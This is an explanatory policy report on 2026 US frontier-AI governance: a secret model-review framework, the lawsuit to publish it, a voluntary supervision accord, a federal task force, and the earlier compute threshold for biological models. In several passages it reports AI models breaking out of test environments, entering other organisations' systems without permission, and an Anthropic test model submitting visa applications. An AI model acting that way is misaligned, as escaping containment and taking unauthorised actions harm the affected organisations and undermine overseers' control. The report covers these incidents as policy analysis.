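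Nvidia, a powerful supporter of open models, sent staff to the meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, favours open models and had met Trump and the commerce secretary in Washington the week before. Participants discussed open models, though Axios' sources gave no details. But Nvidia's interests only partly match those of an open-weight developer. It sells chips both to people who run open models and to labs that train closed ones, so it mainly needs the government not to restrict either. A non-profit that publishes models might also have asked for a way to have them reviewed.

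Officials presented the final text but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios, so even the companies at the meeting are relying partly on memory. Semafor reports that officials promised a public event later in August to promote the framework. Nolan writes that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Because the scheme is voluntary, their agreement does not commit them to submitting any particular model.

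Companies also heard how a review would work. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that officials from several parts of the administration would carry it out, that the models would stay in high-security environments, and that detailed logs would record everyone who used them. Employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own staff, which would be a significant restriction because labs use unreleased models in their own work. They could also be government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk when officials get access to a model. The leaked descriptions do not make clear which is meant.

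### A definition with two undefined terms

Several people who heard about the briefing told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model by three conditions: it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities, and poses national security risks. A model presumably has to meet all three. Only the first is fairly easy to check, because the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. One source told Axios that officials were in effect saying "you know what I mean" and telling developers that they know when they are building a frontier model.

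"State of the art" usually means as good as the best available, so the standard rises as models improve. A model that was the world's best in June might not qualify in December, even though it could do just as much damage. A stricter reading would cover only the best model, so the company in second place would escape review. It is also unclear whether a model must be the best overall or could qualify by leading in one field, such as chemistry. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 had a similar problem because they covered only models more powerful than any already released.

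The phrase "national security risks" could be read narrowly or very broadly. The order provides for a test of cyber capability alone, so on a narrow reading a model that was useless for hacking would pose no relevant risk. In ordinary speech, the phrase would also cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. The leaked accounts don't explain how the definition fits with the NSA's classified threshold. That threshold might make the phrase more precise, but a developer would still need officials to tell it whether its model meets the threshold.

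The June order covers "AI models" without distinguishing closed from open ones. Officials therefore added the condition that a model be closed in the two months when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were commenting on the draft and Huang was meeting the president. It is not known who asked for it. The three labs sell closed models, so the change left the burden of review on them and spared competitors with open models, which makes it an unlikely request from a lab trying to hold back rivals. Outsiders cannot check for regulatory capture because the draft, the companies' requests and the final text are all secret.

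### What the definition means for three companies

The case is simplest for a frontier lab such as OpenAI. If it trains a closed model that beats every rival at finding software flaws, the model is covered on almost any reading. Because the lab attended the briefing, it can plan for the review by leaving 30 days between finishing the model and launching it, setting up a secure environment, and listing customers who might become trusted partners.

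How much a review disadvantages a lab depends mainly on whether its competitors are reviewed too. If every leading lab submits its models, each launches up to a month later and none loses its position. But a lab that doesn't submit can get ahead of one that does. A lab that accepts reviews therefore has a reason to want its closest rivals in the scheme, which may be one benefit of briefing them together.

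An open-weight developer such as the Allen Institute for AI appears to be exempt from the scheme. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to POLITICO. The institute would need no secure room and face no delay, which would help if it is trying to catch up with the leading labs.

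According to Axios, the framework rules out any restriction on open models "once they've been released". Before release, only the developer has the model's weights. It is unclear from the leaked accounts whether officials would treat a powerful model as open at that stage because its developer plans to publish it, or how they would treat a model that a company sells access to for six months before releasing the weights. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

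Whether the reviews cover a company that makes biological models depends on facts the company cannot look up. The Arc Institute publishes its models' weights, so the exemption for open models should cover it. A drug developer that keeps its protein model private meets the first condition. It might also meet the second if its model designs proteins better than any other, and the third if national security is read broadly.

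The narrow reading seems more likely, because the NSA's test measures cyber capability, which a protein model lacks. But the company would be inferring this from the June order without having seen the framework. The order lets developers ask officials whether a model is covered, but Axios reported in September that the industry was still unsure how to approach the government.

The same company might care more about becoming a trusted partner, since early use of a general model could speed up its research. But the selection method puts it at a disadvantage, because officials took names from confidential customer lists, which favours organisations that already buy from a frontier lab. The stated purpose of early access in the order, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, also fits a bank or a power company much better than a biotechnology start-up.

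### Arguments over the closed briefing

TechRadar reports that the White House says parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* argues that if the government published what it checks, a sophisticated attacker would learn what it does not check. A lab that knew the exact test could also train its model to pass it.

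This is a good argument for hiding the test, but the framework is a separate document. The order requires the test to be classified, but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official appeared to accept that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Developers need to know who conducts a review and how long it takes, and, as The Next Web points out, an attacker gains little from this information.

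A better defence of a short invitation list is that few companies can build such models. Officials could hardly go through a confidential text line by line with hundreds of start-ups. Axios' sources thought that many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework anyway, and a developer that never has to submit a model may not need a briefing. It also avoids the cost of following the process. Most smaller developers today probably gain more than they lose by being left out of the scheme.

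The framework affects more companies than it covers, which weakens this defence. Officials invited Nvidia even though it is best known for its chips. Protect Democracy's complaint names others with a stake, including companies that build products on frontier models, independent evaluators, and open-source programmers with no apparent way to become trusted partners. A cybersecurity start-up that is not on the list might find that a larger rival has spent a month using a model the start-up cannot buy.

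Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan they have a different worry, that customers will come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". This is plausible, because a hospital's purchasing department cannot test a model itself and might well treat a federal review as a mark of safety, and an open-weight developer would have nothing comparable to show. But the order creates no seal of approval, and Nolan cites no customer who has changed suppliers. The effect would be more likely if federal agencies began requiring a review before buying a model, or if labs mentioned reviews in their advertising.

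A more immediate objection to the secrecy is that it may discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. A developer that is approaching the frontier and missed the briefing has to decide whether to hand over its most valuable asset under terms it has not read. According to Semafor, people in the industry fear that such companies will stay out. The government would then miss models it wants to see, which is a reason to oppose secrecy even for someone who cares only about national security. Officials could brief such a company privately, but only if they notice it in time.

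The exemption of open models raises a similar difficulty. Nolan observes that the scheme leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But those companies would be unlikely to join a voluntary American review even if it covered open models. The more serious gap concerns American developers. If one of them produced an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, the framework would apparently not call for a review, although nobody could recall the model after its release. The exemption is easier to defend while the best open models remain behind the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues say they are.

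Critics object to the lack of public scrutiny. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules for AI, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews publicly.

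One leaked detail about the framework supports their case. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Axios reported that the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly when they involve unreleased models. Outside experts might have noticed the gap in a published draft. Officials may have left it on purpose or planned to deal with incidents elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell without a published text.

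### The coalition letter and the trusted-partner list

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The signers included the consumer group Public Citizen, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute, POGO and Tech Oversight. They argued that a framework "shared only with the largest AI companies" could distort the market, enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. They also wanted Congress to see the text before writing its own rules.

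The Next Web criticises the coalition for not engaging with the case for secrecy, which is a little unfair because the signers accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework. They ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details, which the government could release while still protecting the test. A bigger limitation is that the signers are mainly advocacy groups and include no well-known AI developer. They describe harm to smaller and open-source labs but give no example of a lab that has suffered it. Smaller labs may be reluctant to complain publicly about officials who could later review their models.

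The letter has not succeeded so far. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the text still unpublished a day later. On October 6, Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported renewed demands from Democrats. A week later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed basic questions about which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

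The trusted-partner list has caused the most confusion among other businesses. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies want early access so they can find weaknesses in their own systems first, and perhaps build products before their competitors. But the government has not published the members' names or the selection criteria.

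Foreign governments also don't know whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners, and Axios could not establish this in August. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

The government's index contains 28 messages from June 25 to September 17 about partners for early access to a covered model, which shows that the list is in use. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but whether any of them is on the list remains secret.

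### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework and related records with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control office. The group also requested records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same order.

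Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that three weeks later no agency had produced any records. Only the cyber director's office had addressed the substance, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the records released by September 30. It argued that the information would soon lose its value because each new model goes through the review before outsiders can examine the rules.

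According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. On October 30 the cyber director's office replied for all four bodies that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them.

The index describes the framework as a seven-page document dated July 31. It also lists a seven-page draft executive order from May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The government cites this draft as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The other 46 pages are the messages about trusted partners. The index has no entry for the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE.

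The government's reasons are stronger for some records than for others. It withheld the partners' names partly as confidential business information, which normally includes a lab's customer list. For the framework, it relies partly on an exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with an official's apparent statement in August that the text was unclassified, unless somebody has classified it since. The government also claims protection for internal advice and presidential communications, but that claim may be weaker because officials had already shown the document to outside companies as a finished product.

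Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6. A judge could order the release of the framework with parts blacked out, which would give developers who missed the briefing their first official text. The government maintains that it can't release any of the records, even in part.

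## The September 2026 accord and the federal task force

On September 29, 2026, while the August framework was still secret, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an agreement on how AI companies should supervise their own models. Trump posted the text online that evening under the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Only a few companies seem to have had a say in it. Five days later Trump announced a task force to continue the work.

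### The guest list

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson hosted the meeting as a lunch at the White House. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that 31 people had confirmed they would attend, and names 19 from business. Eight represented companies that train general AI models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The others came from chipmakers, software and security companies, and investment firms. The smallest business on the list was probably Exiger, which sells software for checking supply chains.

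None of the named guests came from a smaller model developer, a lab that mainly publishes open-weight models, or a company that trains biological models. No union, consumer group or university was on the list either, although unions and civil rights groups had seats at the Senate's first closed forum in 2023. Nvidia gave open models some support in the room, as it did in August.

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but neither company signed, and it is unclear why. Both companies had signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, which xAI had not. No European company signed the accord either. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that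 none was asked to.

### Zuckerberg's draft

The idea came from Zuckerberg, who sat next to Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, compiles the account from reports by Semafor and Politico. After talking to Johnson, Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the lunch. Amodei had his own chance to speak to the president at a private dinner two days before the lunch, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*.

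Several sources say Zuckerberg wrote the first draft. This is unusually direct evidence of access, because in most cases outsiders have to guess which company asked for what. The sources do not describe what officials changed, so it is unclear how much of the final page is his.

The accord sets out four layers of supervision for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

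- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors reads the reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

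Banks have a similar system, in which business units manage their own risks, separate risk staff check them, and auditors check both. Much of it would be familiar to the signers. Google, Meta and Nvidia, as listed companies, already have independent audit committees for their accounts. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies already take some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

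Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents that occurred during testing. The accord has no penalties or timeline, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after these incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive, and thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including on safety.

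### From a voluntary text to a statute

The signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. An aide drafting a bill for Congress could start from the accord because six large companies and the president have already accepted its structure. The aide would change "should" to "must" and add a definition of a frontier model, a deadline and a penalty. Much of the debate would be about those additions, while the choice of audits and board committees over alternatives such as legal liability for harm would already look settled.

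The signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings may matter more than the four layers, because lawmakers often leave technical detail to outside standards. If a statute required auditors to check a company against recognised industry standards, the signers would in effect have written part of the law. A developer outside the group would have to follow standards it had no part in writing.

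The accord could have some legal force even without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But the FTC could enforce the accord this way only against companies that signed it, and it would be hard to show that a company had clearly broken such a general promise.

The accord may also delay or replace a statute. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who told reporters the accord was only "a start", with David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and, in Basu's reading, treated the job as done. The 2023 commitments are a reason to doubt that legislation will follow, since the White House called them a first step towards binding rules that Congress never passed.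 But *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found industry leaders bracing for a Congress under Democratic control. If they expect stricter bills, the accord, a mild text they have already accepted, would be a useful counter-offer.

### What the steps would cost a company of 50

The accord is aimed at frontier developers, so a company of 50 people would normally fall outside it. Such a company could still face the costs if Congress defined a frontier model broadly, or if large customers began to demand the same audits from every supplier. The table gives a rough idea of these costs, using illustrative prices of $300,000 a year for an employee, including benefits and equipment, $300,000 for an annual audit, and $50,000 for an independent director.

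| Step | What a company of 50 might need | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Two engineers | $600,000 |
| Team to check the controls | Two other employees | $600,000 |
| Outside auditor | One audit | $300,000 |
| Board committee | Three independent directors | $150,000 |
| Total | | $1,650,000 |

On these assumptions the company's payroll is $15 million, so the four steps would add 11% to it. A lab with 5,000 employees could spend ten times as much on them, and the cost would be about 1% of its payroll. The exact figures matter less than the difference between these percentages, which arises because the costs barely shrink with the size of the company. A small company still needs a full auditor, and its board committee still needs several members.

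A statute based on the accord could exempt small companies from outside audits but still require them to assess their own controls, as US accounting law does. After the Enron scandal, Congress required listed companies to have outside auditors examine their internal financial controls. Small companies complained about the expense, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares from this requirement.

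Such an exemption would not solve the main problem for open-weight developers, which is that they can't monitor the copies other people run. If a statute made monitoring during deployment a strict duty, an open-weight developer of any size would violate it the day it released a model. Drafters could avoid this by limiting the duty to copies the developer itself runs.

### The Super Intelligence Force

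Trump announced the task force on October 4 and called it the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan points out that it has no budget and no legal authority, so it depends on its leaders' agencies to act.

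Those agencies have considerable power over the signers. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, along with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Stan reports that Ferguson was in the room when the two companies signed the accord. A company under investigation has good reasons to cooperate with the task force, whatever it thinks of the task force's ideas, so access does not simply get companies what they want.

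The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which puts the deadline at about February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses that can be beneficial or harmful; and the control and accountability of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account of the meeting.

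Two projects were under way by mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification. The August framework had no process for public incident reports, and Michael's system would only partly fill that gap because it is designed to inform the government rather than the public.

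Trump promised that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a wider range than attended the lunch. But the list does not name small developers separately, so officials could keep the promise to reach out to AI companies by talking only to the six signers. It is unclear which of these groups the task force has met since October.

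Another option would give companies a more permanent role. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Through such a body, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, usually under a government agency. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers.

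The effect on smaller developers would depend on how the body was set up. The stockbrokers' organisation reserves board seats for small firms. If the accord's signers founded an AI equivalent without such seats, they could decide who may audit a model, what an audit must cover and what membership costs. Their competitors would then have a strong case that the body served its founders. A well-designed body could help small companies by publishing one standard and one set of tests, saving each company the expense of developing its own.

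### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has long been the part of government where companies could deal with technical staff instead of political appointees. That separation is weakening. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

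The centre was already in a weak position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute is running it temporarily. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

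A lab that submits an unreleased model to CAISSI gives the government information about the model's abilities and weaknesses. If the testers report to the White House, that information may reach the officials who negotiate with the lab over the release date or trusted partners. A company in conflict with the administration, as Anthropic was for much of 2026, might fear that officials would use an unfavourable result against it. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry instead that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Either suspicion makes a good test result less valuable to a company, because customers and foreign governments may not trust it.

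Smaller developers have more to lose than frontier labs when test reports are no longer published. A frontier lab with a testing agreement can ask the testers what they found and how. Other companies could learn about the government's methods mainly from those reports, and could use them to check their own models.

So far these are risks rather than documented harms, and neither news story gives an example of an altered finding. The Associated Press also reports an argument in favour of the change, that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems, which a single chain of command might reduce.

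### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Before the lunch, Amodei had called for more government oversight, and in November 2026 he set out what he wanted from Congress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks and submit the models to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the labs, and the government could block a training run it considered too risky. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan would need a new law because the June order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

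Risk assessments and outside tests are the parts of the plan most likely to hurt small companies because, like the accord's audits, they cost roughly the same for large and small developers. On-site evaluators would be even harder for a company of 50 people, which might have to give two outsiders access to everything it does. But Amodei addresses the plan to frontier labs, so whether smaller developers would have these duties depends on how Congress defines a frontier lab. A high threshold for training compute would exclude nearly all of them, including most developers of biological models, but a definition based on dangerous abilities in a single field could include a small biology company.

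The waiting period would mainly burden the leaders. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days before using its best model in research, competitors would have three months to catch up. This is the strongest reason to doubt Sacks's charge, since a company trying to shut out rivals would be unlikely to ask for it. However, who has to wait depends on what "much stronger" is measured against. If the baseline is the best model on the market, only the leaders would wait, but if it is a company's own previous model, a small developer that made a big improvement would have to wait too, even if it was still far behind. The White House made a similar change to the 2023 commitments between July and September of that year.

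The power to block training runs would also affect the largest labs first. A similar intervention cut Anthropic off from its own market for 18 days in June. But officials would have to use their judgement in applying the power, so even a neutrally worded rule could favour companies with better access to them, particularly if the technical advice came from a testing centre under White House control.

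Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is premature because it depends on what the rules say, and Amodei has proposed only an outline. If Congress turns the outline into a bill, the charge would be stronger if Anthropic lobbied against an exemption for small companies, if Congress lowered the threshold without new evidence that smaller models are dangerous, or if the law accepted the leading labs' existing procedures as sufficient but demanded more from newcomers. The charge would be weaker if Anthropic supported a clear exemption and Congress kept the waiting period.

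The same test applies to the accord that Sacks praised. A regulated company drafted it, and it places few new burdens on the signers. The accord may have helped them avoid stricter rules, but showing that would require evidence that officials were preparing such rules before Zuckerberg's draft arrived and dropped them afterwards. That case is harder to make because Trump had opposed new AI safety rules well before the lunch. The accord is also not an example of companies using rules to shut others out, since it does not yet burden competitors.

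## The US reporting threshold for models trained on biological data, 2023 to 2025

Developers of biological models were largely absent from the White House meetings of 2023 and 2026, but a federal rule applied directly to them for 15 months between those meetings. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained very large AI models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the reporting threshold was a thousandth of the training compute set for other models.

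### What a biological model does

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string that uses only four different letters. A biological model learns patterns from large collections of these strings, much as a chatbot learns from text. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter of DNA. ESM3, a protein model from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, learns by filling in gaps. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how its developers turn each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function into symbols, hide some of them and train the model to predict the hidden ones.

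Most models trained on biological data can't hold a conversation. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that could fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion designs shapes that may not exist in nature. Scientists use such tools to develop medicines and vaccines. South Korea and the United Kingdom have approved a COVID-19 vaccine that contains proteins designed on a computer.

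The same abilities might help someone design a harmful protein or pathogen, although that person would still have to make it and get it to work. Frontier labs reduce this kind of risk by training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, which often show what the user wants. This method works poorly for models trained on biological data, because a list of amino acids doesn't show why someone entered it, and a structure predictor that withheld correct answers would fail at its scientific task.

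### Who builds them

In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* listed nearly a hundred models, most of which anyone could download. According to the forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI models*, the organisation now catalogues more than a thousand, though some of the growth comes from wider coverage. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that the United States and China account for most of them.

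University groups build many of the best-known tools, and non-profits such as the Arc Institute build others. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, and also founded Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories. Drug companies are more likely to keep their models private. Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-off, did so with a structure predictor it unveiled in 2026.

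A project can move quickly between these groups, as the ESM models did. They began at Meta, which disbanded the team of a dozen scientists in August 2023 (Goldman, 2024, *Meta axed his AI biology research team*). The team's leader, Alexander Rives, then started EvolutionaryScale and raised $142 million. The models now belong to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Scientific American (2026) describes Biohub's newest structure predictor, ESMFold2, as fully open, with no limits on commercial use.

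### Where the lower number came from

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set the general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³. Companies with models above either threshold had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The Commerce Department could later replace both thresholds with its own.

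The order doesn't explain the choice of 10²³, and officials don't seem to have explained it since. It is unclear whether they consulted anyone who develops biological models. They may have looked at the largest models of the time and picked a round number nearby. Epoch AI found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold and one clearly past it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about 6 × 10²³. BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, trained that model with Tsinghua University, so the American rule would not normally have applied to it.

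Little that is known about the 2023 meetings suggests that officials consulted companies developing biological models. No company that works mainly in biology had signed the White House commitments, and Absci appeared at the Senate's innovation forum only six days before Biden signed the order. Officials could have asked Google and Meta about their protein models, but Meta had just disbanded its protein team, and neither company depended on such models for its income.

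The lower threshold mattered because it meant the reporting duty could apply to much smaller organisations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, a training run of 10²³ operations takes about 69,000 chip-hours and costs roughly $175,000, which a university laboratory with a good grant could afford. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $175 million.

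### Evo 2 and ESM3 against the threshold

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. In Evo 2 a token is a single letter of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The compute Arc used for training was about 22 times the biological threshold but only about one forty-fifth of the general one. Arc would not have had to report a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute.

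For ESM3, NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* gives the largest version's size as 98 billion parameters. The developers' paper reports 771 billion unique tokens of training data, which gives:

6 × (98 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10²³ operations

The paper's own figure is 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice this estimate. Most of the gap is probably because the estimate counts only unique tokens, while the formula requires every token processed during training, including repeats. Developers with limited data often train on the same protein more than once. The published figure implies about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, which would mean the model processed each unique token 2.4 times on average.

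ESM3 is over the threshold on either figure, but an error of that size could change the result for a model closer to it. The table compares five models. The figures for AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion come from Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, and the figure for Evo 2 is the estimate above.

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Multiple of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 |
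| ESM3 (largest) | EvolutionaryScale | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 6 × 10²³ | 6 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | 1.38 × 10²³ | 1.4 |
| RFdiffusion | University of Washington | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | 0.002 |

Rivera counts AlphaFold 3 as over the threshold, but the threshold may not apply to it, because the model learned largely from protein structures and the order refers only to sequence data.

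The lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left a larger gap. Epoch AI calculates that a developer could train a general model with 10²⁵ operations, include every known protein sequence, and not have to report it, because most of the training data would be ordinary text. Such a model might match or beat a smaller biological model that did have to be reported. A frontier lab could therefore train on the same biological data as a specialist without triggering the lower threshold.

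### The reporting duty in practice

The Commerce Department began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing large models. In a September notice in the Federal Register (2024), it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. The proposal kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and left biological models to "a separate survey". The department doesn't seem to have published that survey before the order ended.

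Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and therefore certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small organisations. That conclusion was reasonable for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it would have been much harder to defend for models above 10²³. The proposal's definition of a company included universities and research centres, so a laboratory could have had the same duties as OpenAI.

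The department estimated that complying with its general rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. A frontier lab would hardly notice this, but a research group might have to take a scientist off other work. The separate survey could have required less work, and leaving biology for later may have been sensible because it avoided imposing a system designed for chatbots. The delay also meant that the smallest developers under the order were the last to learn their duties.

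EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force, so the company presumably had to report the largest version. Arc released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order ended, but the duty also covered training that was planned or under way, so Arc may have had to report Evo 2 earlier. The law the department relied on makes such reports confidential, so outsiders can't check what either developer told the government.

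### What developers disclosed and left out

Both organisations published some of their safety decisions. Before training the first Evo model, researchers at the Arc Institute removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They later consulted outside experts in fields such as epidemiology about misuse and other ethical concerns. Arc also excluded such genomes from the training data for Evo 2.

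EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 in three sizes and released the weights of only the smallest, ESM3-open. For this version, it removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins from the training data. The developers then compared ESM3-open with a similar model trained on unfiltered data. ESM3-open was clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and about as good at most other tasks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommends this kind of comparison as a basis for wider safety testing, because the developers reused an existing scientific benchmark.

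ESM3-open was probably never near the reporting threshold of 10²³ operations. With 1.4 billion parameters, it would have had to train on about 12 trillion tokens to reach it. The threshold therefore applied to the version EvolutionaryScale kept under its own control, but not to the one anybody could download and modify.

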